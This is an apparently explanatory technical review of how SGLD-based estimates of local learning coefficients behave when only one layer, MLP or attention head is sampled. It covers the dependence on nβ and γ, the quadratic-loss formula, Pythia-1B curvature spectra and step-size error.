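# Reliability of SGLD-based estimates of local learning coefficients for parameter subsets

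## What is estimated when only part of a network is sampled

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a trained neural network's loss constrains its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is the network's average error on some data; for a language model it is usually the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Many other weight settings near a trained solution have almost as low a loss, and the LLC measures how fast this set shrinks as the allowed gap in loss gets smaller. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and proposed estimating the LLC by random sampling.

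Researchers now run the same estimator on parts of networks. They sample only the weights of one layer, one MLP (the block in each transformer layer that processes each token position separately) or one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions), and hold all the other weights at their trained values. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version. The most detailed test of it so far is a preprint by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which covers one language model, Pythia-1B, and mainly one synthetic task, matching nested brackets.

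The sampling code returns a number even if that number doesn't approximate anything. Lau and colleagues could compare whole-network estimates with theoretical values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. For transformers nobody knows the true value, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so readers have to judge a component-level estimate by the method used to produce it, and to do that they need to know what the estimate is supposed to approximate.

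### The coefficient as a rate of shrinking

Take the trained weights w₀ and a small ball around them in which no setting has a lower loss. For a tolerance δ, let vol(δ) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than δ. As δ goes to zero, this volume follows the law

vol(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(m−1)

and the exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m, the multiplicity, equals 1 in most simple examples, and the logarithm then drops out.

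A regular example is the loss w₁² + w₂², with its minimum at the origin. The settings with loss below δ form a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1. In general, if the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose d half-axes each shrink like √δ, so its volume shrinks like δ^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Steepness affects the constant c but not the exponent. For example, replacing w₁² with 100w₁² turns the disc into an ellipse with a tenth of the area, but halving δ still halves that area.

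Lau and colleagues use the loss w₁²w₂⁴ as a degenerate example. It also has two weights and a minimum at the origin, but the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a four-armed star along them. Inside a square of side 2, the star's area is close to 8δ^(1/4) for a small tolerance δ, so λ = 1/4. Halving δ reduces the disc's area by half but the star's by only about 16%. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting when δ halves, which is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for the star.

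When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, the LLC is the sum of the directions' contributions. A direction along which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, one along which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and one that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. People therefore often describe the LLC as half the effective number of constrained directions.

The LLC is a count, so it is a poor guide to the importance of weights. Ji and colleagues give an example with a single weight θ, where the model outputs a Gaussian with unit variance and mean sθ, and training has set θ to 1. The LLC is 1/2 for every positive s. However, setting θ to zero changes the output by a KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) of s²/2, which can be arbitrarily small or large depending on s.

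### Freezing the rest of the network

Wang and colleagues define the component-level LLC, which they call the weight-refined LLC, by splitting the weights into two groups, U and V. V holds the component's weights and U holds everything else, so the trained weights become a pair (u₀, v₀). The definition is the same as before, except that U stays fixed at u₀. Here vol(δ) is the volume of the settings v near v₀ for which the loss at (u₀, v) exceeds the loss at (u₀, v₀) by less than δ, and the component-level LLC is the exponent with which that volume shrinks.

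The estimate for a component depends on the frozen weights, because the rest of the network determines how much a change in the component affects the output. It also depends on the data over which the loss is averaged. The same attention head can have one value on ordinary text and another on computer code, and Wang and colleagues use this by deliberately changing the data.

Researchers mostly use such values to study how a network develops during training. An LLC for the whole network can show that something changed between two training checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), but not where. With one curve per head, a researcher can look for which heads change and when. Wang and colleagues did this for all sixteen heads of a small two-layer transformer over about 50,000 training steps. They report that heads of the same functional type have similar curves, and they hope that such curves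 may eventually replace detailed head-by-head analysis. The usual alternative, *mechanistic interpretability*, explains a computation by finding the components that carry it out and intervening on them. This takes a lot of manual work for each task and checkpoint, whereas sampling is easy to automate. Ji and colleagues ran the estimator on every head, MLP and layer of Pythia-1B, and on the full model, at all 154 public checkpoints and on two versions of their task, for a total of 49,588 estimates.

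Researchers partly choose which parameters count as a component. In most code, an attention head has no weight matrices of its own. A layer stores one query, one key, one value and one output matrix, and each head uses a slice of each. The query and key slices determine which positions the head attends to, the value slice determines what it reads there, and the output slice determines what it writes back. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, "one head" means these four slices plus the head's parts of the query, key and value biases. In Pythia-1B, where the model's internal vectors have 2,048 entries and a head works with 256, a head has 4 × 2,048 × 256 + 3 × 256 = 2,097,920 parameters, compared with 33,564,672 in an MLP.

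The layer adds a single output bias after summing the contributions of all its heads, so the bias belongs to no single head. Ji and colleagues freeze it. One could also assign it to one head or treat it as a separate component, but anyone who reports a value for "a head" should state which choice they made. If each head's mask includes the shared bias, every head's estimate includes the same 2,048 parameters.

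The LLC is at most d/2, where d is the parameter count. For a Pythia-1B head, this bound is about 1.05 million. The true value must be lower because some directions in the head's parameter space don't change its function. For example, any invertible change of basis can be applied to the 256 numbers that pass from the value slice to the output slice, then undone in the output slice, without changing the function. These changes of basis alone account for 256² = 65,536 directions.

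### The estimator and the sampled distribution

Nobody can measure a volume in two million dimensions directly. The estimator uses an average instead. One draws weight settings v at random from a distribution that favours low loss and closeness to the trained weights,

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ · L(u₀, v) − (γ/2) · ‖v − v₀‖² )

and computes

estimate = nβ × [ mean of L(u₀, v) over the draws − L(u₀, v₀) ].

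Here L is the average loss on the data set, n is the number of data points, and β is a temperature parameter. Both formulas depend on n and β only through their product nβ, the inverse temperature. The localization strength γ sets how tightly a Gaussian term holds the draws near v₀.

A short calculation shows why an average loss can recover a volume exponent. Suppose we ignore the Gaussian term, stay inside a small ball, and assume that vol(δ) is exactly proportional to δ^λ. If we picked settings uniformly, the probability of an excess loss below δ would be proportional to δ^λ, so the density at δ would be proportional to δ^(λ−1). The sampled distribution multiplies this density by exp(−nβ·δ), which gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ.

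Lau and colleagues derived the same formula differently. The negative logarithm of the total probability that a Bayesian model gives to a sample of size n grows like n times the minimal loss plus λ·log n. They estimate this quantity with an average at inverse temperature β = 1/log n and then solve for λ.

### One masked SGLD update

To produce the draws, nearly everyone uses stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting from the trained weights, each update computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, takes a small step downhill, adds a pull back towards the trained weights, and adds Gaussian noise. For a component the update is

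w ← w + M ⊙ { −(ε/2) · [ nβ · ∇L_B(w) + γ · (w − w₀) ] + √ε · ξ }

where L_B is the loss on the batch, ε is the step size, and ξ holds a fresh standard normal number for every weight. The mask M has a 1 for each weight in V and a 0 for each weight in U, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

The mask must apply to every term in the bracket, including the gradient, the pull and the noise. If the code masks the gradient and the pull but not the noise, every weight that should be frozen performs an unrestrained random walk. After 200 updates at ε = 0.001, each has drifted by a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, and the average loss would mostly reflect damage to the rest of the network. If the code masks the noise but not the gradient, the rest of the network continues training during the measurement. Both errors are easy to catch by checking after a run that the weights in U exactly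 equal their trained values.

Conventions for the step size also vary. Lau et al. and Ji et al. both multiply the gradient by ε/2 and give the noise a variance of ε. Code that multiplies the gradient by ε instead needs a noise variance of 2ε to sample the same distribution, so a step size copied from one convention to the other is off by a factor of two.

Seven settings govern a run:

- The inverse temperature nβ weighs the loss against the noise. A higher value concentrates the draws at lower loss.
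- The localization strength γ sets the pull towards the trained weights. With no loss term at all, each weight would spread by 1/√γ, which is about 0.07 for γ = 200.
- The step size ε sets how far one update moves the weights. Small steps explore slowly. Large ones distort the distribution, because the update samples it correctly only in the limit of small steps, and they can make the run blow up.
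- The batch size determines how noisy the gradient is. Batch noise comes on top of the noise that the formula adds on purpose, and the formula makes no correction for it.
- Chains are separate runs from the same starting point with different random noise. A single chain gives no way to see whether another would have ended somewhere else.
- Draws are the weight settings that enter the average. More of them reduce the random error, though neighbouring draws are similar and count for less than independent ones would.
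- Burn-in is the number of initial updates that one throws away. Each chain starts at the trained weights, where the excess loss is zero by construction, so the early updates usually drag the average down.

Each update takes roughly as much compute as one training step. Lau and colleagues avoid another pass through the data by using the batch loss, already computed for the gradient, to estimate the full loss at that draw.

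The published settings for single heads are far apart:

| Setting | Wang and colleagues, two-layer transformer | Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the whole model | about 3 million | about 1 billion |
| nβ | 30 | 1.77 |
| γ | 200 | 0.012 |
| ε | 0.001 | 0.000025 |
| Chains | 4 | 2 |
| Burn-in | 0 | 100, but kept in the average |
| Draws per chain | 200 | 60 after burn-in |

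Between the two columns, nβ differs by a factor of 17 and γ by a factor of almost 17,000. Some difference is expected because the models differ greatly in size, but both nβ and γ affect the estimate, so a head's value from one study is not comparable with a head's value from the other. The same caution applies within a single study. Ji and colleagues used γ = 0.025 and a smaller step for MLPs than for heads, so a gap between a head and an MLP in that sweep partly reflects the settings. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of sampling methods, also estimated single-head values at several checkpoints and tried four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003.

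### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

Component-level values can't be treated as shares of a total. For example, the LLCs of a layer's heads need not add up to the layer's LLC. Ji and colleagues give two counterexamples, each a loss with only two weights.

Let the loss be (u + v)², where u is the only weight of one component and v the only weight of another. A rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other. Settings with loss below δ satisfy |u + v| < √δ and form a diagonal strip whose width shrinks like √δ while its length stays the same, so the full model has λ = 1/2. If v is frozen at zero, the loss becomes u², the low-loss settings form an interval of length 2√δ, and the component-level value is also 1/2. By symmetry, v alone has 1/2 as well. The two component values sum to 1, twice the value for the full model, because the sum counts their shared constraint twice.

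The second loss is u²v², at the origin. With v frozen at zero, the loss is zero for every u, so the low-loss region never shrinks and u alone has λ = 0. The same holds for v with u frozen. When both weights are sampled, the loss is below δ where |uv| < √δ. The area of this region shrinks like √δ·log(1/δ), so the pair has λ = 1/2, even though the separate values sum to 0.

This second case is less artificial than it looks. Ji and colleagues obtain it from a model with output a + b − ab and trained weights a = b = 1. Set either weight to zero and the output is still 1; set both to zero and it drops to 0. Each weight backs up the other. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1 the output is 1 − uv, and its squared error is u²v². A researcher who sampled such components one at a time would conclude that the loss constrains neither of them. (The logarithm in the area also makes the joint value hard to measure: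 even a perfect sampler would return about 1/2 − 1/log(nβ), and that gap closes very slowly.)

The error has a known sign when the loss is exactly quadratic. Ji and colleagues prove that the joint estimate is then at most the sum of the separate estimates, with equality when the components do not interact. In Pythia-1B, they found that the joint estimate for the first layer's eight heads was 5.8% below the sum, so those heads overlapped only modestly at the scale they measured. The rule does not apply to the loss u²v² because it has no quadratic part at the origin.

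Freezing can also change the kind of minimum one measures. For the loss (y + x²)², the low-loss region is a thin band around a parabola and λ = 1/2, as for any single well-behaved constraint. Freezing y at zero leaves a loss of x⁴, for which λ = 1/4. A component can therefore be degenerate in this way even when the network around it is not. Because the second derivative of x⁴ is zero at the minimum, counting constrained directions from second derivatives alone would give 0 for x.

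### What the estimator assumes

The gamma-distribution argument works only under certain conditions, and a component-level estimate inherits all of them.

- The trained weights are a local minimum of the loss. For a component this need hold only over the directions in V, a weaker demand than for the full network. It must hold for the loss and the data in the sampler, though, and weights that minimize the loss on general text need not minimize it on bracket strings. Wang and colleagues concede that they have no clear way to verify a minimum and that checkpoints in mid-training are unlikely to be one. When the condition fails the estimate can come out negative, which no true LLC can be.
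- The chain has converged, meaning that its draws follow the stated distribution and no longer depend on where the chain began. A few hundred updates is a short walk in a space of two million dimensions.
- The draws stay local. The definition has a ball with a hard edge. Lau and colleagues replace the ball with the Gaussian pull because a hard edge makes sampling difficult, and a weak pull lets the draws travel to regions where the loss has quite a different shape. Their average loss then describes those regions.
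- The inverse temperature is large enough. The volume law holds in the limit of small δ, and the draws reach small excess losses only when nβ is large. At a moderate nβ the estimate depends on how steep each direction is as well as on how many directions the loss constrains.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. A large nβ makes the steepest directions narrow, so the step size must be small, and the chain then needs much longer to spread out along the flat directions. Raising γ shortens the distance the chain has to cover, but if the pull from γ outweighs the loss, the draws reflect that pull and carry little information about which directions the loss constrains.

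## Setting the inverse temperature and the localization strength

The inverse temperature nβ and the localization strength γ define the distribution that a chain should sample. The other settings only affect how well the chain samples it. Changing nβ or γ therefore shifts the estimate even with a perfect sampler, and for a quadratic loss one can calculate by how much.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

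Suppose the excess loss near the trained weights is ½ Σ μᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the displacement along direction i and the curvature μᵢ measures how steeply the loss rises that way. (The directions are the eigenvectors of the component's matrix of second derivatives, and the μᵢ are its eigenvalues.) The sampled distribution is then

p(x) ∝ exp( −½ Σᵢ (nβ·μᵢ + γ) · xᵢ² )

so each xᵢ is an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1/(nβ·μᵢ + γ). Direction i adds ½μᵢ/(nβ·μᵢ + γ) to the average excess loss. Multiplying by nβ, summing over directions, and dividing top and bottom by γ gives

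estimate = ½ Σᵢ (nβ/γ)μᵢ / (1 + (nβ/γ)μᵢ).

Ji and colleagues derive the same formula and note that it is half the "effective number of well-determined parameters" in David MacKay's 1992 work on Bayesian statistics.

The inverse temperature and the localization strength affect the estimate only through their ratio nβ/γ, which sets a threshold on curvature. A direction with curvature γ/(nβ) contributes 1/4, half the maximum. Directions with much higher curvature contribute almost 1/2, and those with much lower curvature contribute almost nothing.

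When nβ/γ is large enough that every direction with any curvature exceeds the threshold, the estimate is half the number of such directions, which is the true LLC of a quadratic loss. When nβ/γ is so small that every direction is far below the threshold, the denominators are all close to 1 and the estimate is approximately (nβ/2γ) · Σμᵢ, which is the total curvature, or trace, multiplied by a constant that the experimenter chose. One direction with curvature 100 then counts as much as ten thousand directions with curvature 0.01. Averaging the curvature along random directions also gives the trace, without a sampling chain.

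Suppose a component has three directions, with curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, and nβ = 30. Its true local learning coefficient is 1.5, because all three directions are constrained.

| γ | nβ/γ | Share of μ = 100 | Share of μ = 1 | Share of μ = 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.469 | 0.065 | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.065 | 1.03 |
| 0.02 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 1.47 |

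This table contains no sampling error, so even an infinitely long, perfectly accurate run at γ = 200 would return 0.53. The quantity being measured depends on the settings, so an estimate quoted without them is incomplete. The usual notation omits them. For example, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) writes the estimate as a function of the trained weights and the sample size, although its formula also contains β and γ.

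A natural precaution is to vary nβ and see whether the estimate settles. If the estimate doubles when nβ doubles, it is measuring the trace. If it doesn't change, the directions included so far are fully counted, but a larger nβ may add others. The estimate levels off wherever there is a wide gap between curvatures, then climbs again as nβ increases. At γ = 200 in the example, doubling nβ from 30 to 60 raises the estimate only from 0.53 to 0.60, even though two of the three directions are still mostly missing.

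Ji and colleagues also give an identity that yields the slope from a single run. A 1% increase in nβ changes the estimate by 1% of the difference between the estimate and (nβ)² times the variance of the loss over the draws. On a plateau, this difference is zero. The identity holds for a converged chain and the loss over the full dataset. Batch losses vary more from draw to draw because the batches differ, so using them would make the estimate look flatter than it is.

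### No plateau in Pythia-1B

How close a real component comes to the bottom row of that table depends on its curvatures. Ji and colleagues measured these curvatures for all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at each of the 154 checkpoints.

Ji and colleagues used as their loss the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the perturbed model, averaged over the positions in bracket strings where a closing bracket comes next. This *reference KL loss* is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so every checkpoint is at an exact minimum. Its matrix of second derivatives there is the *Fisher matrix*. For a single head, this matrix has about two million rows and is too large to write out in full, but automatic differentiation can multiply it by a vector. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a standard numerical method, estimates the distribution of its eigenvalues from four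 random vectors, with 32 such multiplications for each. Ji and colleagues put that distribution into the quadratic formula, which gave them the estimate at any nβ/γ without running a chain that might fail to converge.

The next table gives the median result over the 144 components as a fraction of the trace approximation's prediction. The ratios are for displacements measured relative to the size of the weights, as explained below, so they are not comparable with ratios for raw weights.

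| nβ/γ | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 10³ | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 10⁴ | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 10⁵ | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.04 |

When nβ/γ is below about 10, the fraction is 1 and the estimate equals the rescaled trace. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase in nβ/γ reduces the fraction by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the estimate by a factor of about 4, so the estimate grows roughly as (nβ/γ)^0.6. If the number of constrained directions had levelled off, the fraction would fall tenfold at each step and the estimate would stay constant. The estimate grows even faster at higher ratios, by a factor of 6.7 from 10⁶ to 10⁷ and 8.4 from 10⁷ to 10⁸.

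The growth is faster because the curvature is spread thinly over many directions. In these units, a typical head at the final checkpoint has a total curvature of about 0.1 over 2.1 million directions, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per direction on average. Most directions begin to contribute noticeably only when nβ/γ reaches the tens of millions, and the smallest eigenvalues that Ji and colleagues found are near 10⁻⁹. Combining the head's total curvature with the median fractions puts the estimate at roughly 140 when nβ/γ is 10⁴ and roughly 2,000 when it is 10⁶, compared with an upper bound of 1.05 million.

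Numerical noise doesn't explain the missing plateau. At a ratio of 10⁶, the estimates from the four random vectors have a standard deviation of only 1.4%, and a second batch of bracket strings gave similar fractions for the 33 components that Ji and colleagues remeasured. So for a head or MLP of this model, on this task, no setting in the measured range lets one read off a coefficient. An estimate at a large ratio is roughly the number of directions steeper than γ/nβ. That number can be worth knowing, but it depends on a threshold that the experimenter picked.

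### Raising nβ and lowering γ are different moves

In the quadratic formula, a tenfold increase in nβ has the same effect as a tenfold cut in γ. With a real loss, the effects differ because the two changes send the draws to different places. Along a direction with no curvature, the draws spread by 1/√γ whatever nβ is. Lowering γ lets them spread further along such directions, into regions where the quadratic approximation no longer applies. Raising nβ leaves the spread along flat directions unchanged and narrows it along steep ones.

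Ji and colleagues kept displacements small when they tested the formula at large ratios. To reach a ratio of 10⁴, they gave each weight a standard deviation of 1.25% of its tensor's typical size, which required nβ = 64 million. They then drew settings from the Gaussian distribution that the quadratic loss implies and computed how much using the real loss instead would shift the estimate. The median shift was 0.032%, and nine out of ten shifts were below 0.33%, so the quadratic formula is practically exact at these displacements.

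With nβ = 30, the same ratio would need γ = 0.003 in the same units, and a flat direction would spread by 18 times the typical size of a weight. Nothing suggests that the loss is still quadratic at that distance. If the experimenter instead keeps nβ = 30 and limits the spread to a tenth of the typical weight, nβ/γ is 0.3 and the estimate is a rescaled trace. For these components, a conventional nβ can therefore give draws near the trained weights or a count of constrained directions, but not both. Ji and colleagues had this problem with their own SGLD chains, which either left the region where the model's predictions are preserved or reflected little besides the Gaussian pull.

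A very large nβ would avoid this dilemma, at the cost of smaller steps and a longer run.

Multiplying nβ and γ by the same factor helps check whether the draws stay where the loss is quadratic. A factor of four, for example, halves the spread in every direction but leaves the quadratic formula's estimate unchanged. Ji and colleagues show that if the loss is nearly quadratic at that scale, the leading correction to the formula shrinks by a factor of four. If the SGLD estimate barely changes, that is consistent with draws that stay in the quadratic region, but a large change shows that the draws were outside it or that the chain had not converged.

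### An estimate that moved by orders of magnitude

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give an example of how strongly the estimate can depend on γ. They study *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early and only much later starts to get new examples right. They estimated the LLC of a whole two-layer network with a squaring activation that learns addition modulo a prime number. For one trained model, changing only the localization strength and the sampler's step size changed the estimates by orders of magnitude. They report a "log-linear" relationship between γ and the estimate at each step size they tried.

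The quadratic formula suggests that their explanation is wrong, which is that the volume of parameter space open to the sampler grows exponentially as the sampler becomes less localized. If γ is cut by a factor of 100, the Gaussian in a direction with zero curvature becomes ten times wider. With a thousand such directions, the volume grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but the estimate doesn't change because a flat direction contributes zero at every γ. The estimator depends on how the volume changes with nβ, so any factor that is the same at every nβ drops out.

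The formula gives a simpler explanation. As long as most of the curvature lies below the threshold, the estimate is proportional to 1/γ, so raising γ a thousandfold lowers the estimate a thousandfold. A spectrum like Pythia-1B's in the range from 10⁴ to 10⁶ would lower it by a factor of about 4 for each tenfold increase in γ. On a log-log plot of the estimate against γ, both look like straight lines, with slopes of −1 and −0.6. The formula never gives a slope steeper than −1 or an estimate that rises with γ, so a plot that shows either is evidence that the loss isn't quadratic or the chain hasn't converged.

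The second possibility is plausible here. The formula contains no step size, so any differences between step sizes at the same γ come from the sampler. At the baseline settings in Cullen and colleagues (γ = 5, a step size of 0.0001, 100 burn-in updates and 600 draws), a flat direction has reached only about 30% of its eventual variance when the chain ends.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that estimates are difficult to compare with theoretical values, and that one must hold the sampler's settings constant when comparing estimates with each other. Both conclusions hold whether or not their explanation is right. They therefore interpret their estimates only up to an unknown scale, and find that the final estimate grows linearly with the prime p and with the number of hidden units K, as their theoretical formula λ = ½K(3p − 1) predicts. This is a weak test of the estimator because the network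 has 3pK weights, so any quantity that is roughly constant per weight, including the trace, would also grow linearly in p and in K.

Using the same settings for every component also doesn't guarantee that the estimates rank the components correctly. For example, suppose one component has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 10 directions of curvature 1,000, so the true values are 50 and 5. With nβ/γ = 100 for both components, the estimates are 49.5 and 5.0, which is the right order. With nβ/γ = 0.0001 for both, the estimates are 0.005 and 0.45, and the second component appears about 90 times as constrained as the first.

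The same paper recommends correcting for finite temperature by computing the estimate at several values of nβ, fitting a straight line against 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept. This is meant to correct for the logarithm in the volume law, and it assumes that any other distortion is negligible. That assumption can fail badly with a Gaussian pull of fixed strength. In the three-direction example with γ = 2, exact estimates at nβ = 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 are 1.03, 1.16, 1.30 and 1.42. The fitted intercept is 1.75, which is further from the true value of 1.5 than the estimate at nβ = 1,000, and higher than is possible for any model with three weights.

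### From the whole model to a component

Researchers often want to reuse settings that work for a full network on a single head. This fails for several reasons, starting with the number of weights. Under the Gaussian pull alone, a quadratic loss rises on average by the total curvature divided by 2γ, and a model's total curvature is the sum over its parts. Ji and colleagues list half the total curvature for 33 components of Pythia-1B at the final checkpoint. This value is 0.05 for a typical head and 4.7 for all 33 components together. If each weight spreads by a tenth of its tensor's typical size, the formula gives an average KL divergence of 0.0005 nats for the head and 0.047 nats for the group. The group's figure is more than twice the 0.02 nats above which Ji and colleagues regard predictions as changed. Holding the group to the head's average rise would take a γ about 95 times as strong.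 A γ that suits the full model is therefore much stronger than a head requires, and it pushes the head's estimate down towards the trace.

Curvature also differs by type of component. In the same list, the 21 heads range from 0.035 to 0.081 and the 12 MLPs from 0.13 to 0.52. An MLP has sixteen times as many weights as a head, so its curvature is greater in total but smaller per weight, and the same value of nβ/γ puts the cutoff at different places in the two spectra. A component's steepest direction is never steeper than the whole model's if the loss and the units are the same. A component can therefore take at least as high an nβ at a given step size, and settings inherited from the full model leave any extra room unused.

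Spectra also change during training. The total curvature of a Pythia-1B component fell by a median factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training. With fixed settings, a component is therefore closer to the trace limit at some checkpoints than at others, as the two columns of the Pythia-1B table show.

The scale of the loss is easier to overlook, but dividing the loss by three has the same effect as dividing nβ by three, because it divides every curvature by three. In the SGLD runs of Ji and colleagues, only positions before a closing bracket contribute to the loss, but the average is taken over all positions. The loss, and therefore the estimate, depends on how frequent closing brackets are in the data. Switching from an average over all tokens to an average over the relevant ones changes the effective inverse temperature, even if nβ is kept fixed.

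### Raw weights or relative displacements

The localization term ½γ‖v − v₀‖² penalizes a change of a given size equally in every weight, although typical weight sizes differ between tensors. At γ = 200, it allows a spread of 0.07. In a tensor whose root-mean-square (RMS) entry is 0.02, that spread is 3.5 times the typical weight, so the draws effectively replace the tensor with noise. In a tensor with an RMS of 0.2, it is 35% of the typical weight. A single γ applied to unscaled weights therefore perturbs small-weight tensors more relative to their size. If a component contains both kinds of tensor, the estimate mostly reflects damage to the small-weight ones unless the loss constrains them.

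Ji and colleagues avoid this in their curvature measurements by expressing each displacement in units of its tensor's RMS. If the RMS is s, a displacement of u in these units moves a weight by s·u. An ordinary SGLD implementation can get the same effect by giving each tensor its own pull, γ/s², and its own step size, ε·s². With a spread of 0.1 in relative units, the tensor with RMS 0.02 gets a raw pull of 250,000 and the tensor with RMS 0.2 gets 2,500.

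The true LLC is the same in raw and relative units, because stretching the axes doesn't change the exponent. But the estimate at a finite nβ/γ changes, because a curvature μ in raw units becomes s²μ in relative units. With s = 0.1, a curvature of 1 becomes 0.01, and at nβ/γ = 15 that direction's contribution drops from 0.47 to 0.07. Part of this drop only reflects the change of units, and a larger ratio would undo it. However, s differs between tensors, so no single change of ratio undoes it for all of them, and the ranking of components can change with the units.

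Rescalings that don't change the network's function provide an argument for relative units. For example, multiplying a head's value slice and value bias by ten and dividing its output slice by ten doesn't change what the head computes. In raw units, however, this will generally change the head's estimate at a finite ratio. Measuring each slice relative to its own current RMS keeps the estimate the same, because equal relative displacements still produce equal changes in the output.

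The RMS can come from the final checkpoint or from the checkpoint being measured. Ji and colleagues use the final checkpoint's values throughout, so that one unit of displacement is the same change in raw weights at every stage of training. For seven components they repeated the measurement with each checkpoint's own values. The two versions of a component's curvature over training had a median rank correlation of 0.60, and for some components they differ substantially. For head 1 of layer 14, half the total curvature goes from 0.048 at initialization to 0.050 at the end of training when measured with the final checkpoint's RMS, with a dip in between. With each checkpoint's own RMS, it goes from 0.001 to 0.050. The head therefore ends training about as sensitive to absolute changes in its weights as it began, but fifty times as sensitive to relative changes. Using each checkpoint's own RMS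 also has a practical weakness, because a tensor with entries close to zero, as a bias vector may have early in training, barely moves.

### What speaks for the published choices

The ratio nβ/γ makes the published settings easier to compare. The first three rows of this table show settings that researchers used. The last row combines the theoretical default nβ for a data set of a million points with a small γ.

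| Settings | nβ | γ | nβ/γ | Curvature that earns half a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, single heads | 30 | 200 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Cullen and colleagues, whole network | 30 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Ji and colleagues, single heads | 1.77 | 0.012 | 148 | 0.007 |
| n/log n with n = 1,000,000 | 72,000 | 10 | 7,200 | 0.00014 |

The third row needs a correction because the ratio of 148 describes the target distribution, which the chains never came close to reaching. At a step size of 0.000025, the pull of γ = 0.012 would take millions of updates to have any effect, and the chains ran for 160. The length of the run limited the spread of the weights to about 0.06, roughly as if γ had been 250.

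With the settings of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, γ has a large effect. At γ = 200 and a step size of 0.001, the chain loses its dependence on its starting point along a flat direction in about ten updates, so 200 draws are enough to sample such directions. At γ = 2 this would take about a thousand updates, five times the length of the run. The best argument for so strong a pull is that a short chain can reach its target distribution, which makes it practical to repeat the run for every head at every checkpoint. The drawback is that a direction needs a curvature of 6.7 to contribute even half its full amount to the estimate. For any head whose curvature is mostly below that, the estimates will follow total curvature more closely than the number of constrained directions. The theory gives no special reason to choose nβ = 30, which would correspond there to a data set of about 150 points.

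The default nβ = n/log n sets the temperature at which Lau and colleagues' derivation connects the average loss to the LLC. Because nβ grows with n, the threshold falls towards zero as the data set grows, provided γ stays fixed. But the theory concerns the limit of large n, and in practice the rule depends on what one counts as a data point. Ji and colleagues measured curvature on 128 strings with 5,475 positions before a closing bracket. Counting strings gives nβ = 26, and counting positions gives 636. (The value they used for SGLD, 1.77, can't come from this rule, because n/log n is never below 2.7.) Even a million data points may be too few for a component of this kind. With nβ = 72,000 and a spread of a tenth of the typical weight, the ratio in relative units is about 720. At that ratio, the estimate based on the Pythia-1B spectrum is around 60% of the trace approximation, so it has begun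 to behave like a count of directions but is still far from a pure count.

Published advice on γ consists of rules of thumb. Lau and colleagues warn against setting γ so high that the localization pull outweighs the loss. They recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and lowering the step size instead when chains diverge or move into regions of lower loss. The quadratic formula shows that the pull outweighs the loss in every direction whose curvature is well below γ/(nβ), so a γ of 10 may be harmless at nβ = 72,000 and far too strong at nβ = 2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) used γ = 1.0 for deep linear networks and discarded the first 90% of each chain, but some runs still diverged. Cullen and colleagues advise raising nβ before adding any pull. A transformer head still needs some pull, because it has tens of thousands of directions that don't affect its function,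 and the chain would otherwise drift along them indefinitely.

Some authors instead choose γ to keep the sampler numerically stable. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that its settings needed tuning for this purpose, and uses γ = 5.0, a step size of 0.003 and 500 steps in one experiment. Stability is necessary, but a range of γ values will usually achieve it, and each gives a different estimate.

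It is more defensible to fix the units first, then choose γ so that samples don't spread far enough along directions with no curvature to disrupt the model's predictions, and then raise nβ as far as the step size and compute budget allow. Estimating the component's coefficient at three or four values of nβ, spread over at least a factor of 100, shows whether the estimate behaves like a trace, a count or something in between. A published value should include the results of that sweep, nβ, γ, the units of displacement and the positions over which the loss is averaged.

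## Setting the step size and choosing the sampler

Raising the inverse temperature brings an estimate closer to a count of constrained directions, but it also narrows the distribution the chain has to sample. Large steps spread the draws too far along the steepest directions, and very small steps barely move the chain away from the trained weights.

### Steps that are too large

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate the error exactly. Take one direction with curvature μ and write h = nβμ + γ, so that the correct variance is 1/h. With the full gradient, the SGLD update along this direction is

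x ← (1 − εh/2)·x + √ε·ξ

Each update multiplies the variance by (1 − εh/2)² and then adds ε. The two effects balance when

variance = 1 / ( h·(1 − εh/4) ).

The variance is 5% too large at εh = 0.19 and twice the correct value at εh = 2. Between 2 and 4, the factor 1 − εh/2 is negative, so the chain tends to jump across the minimum. Above 4, the chain diverges.

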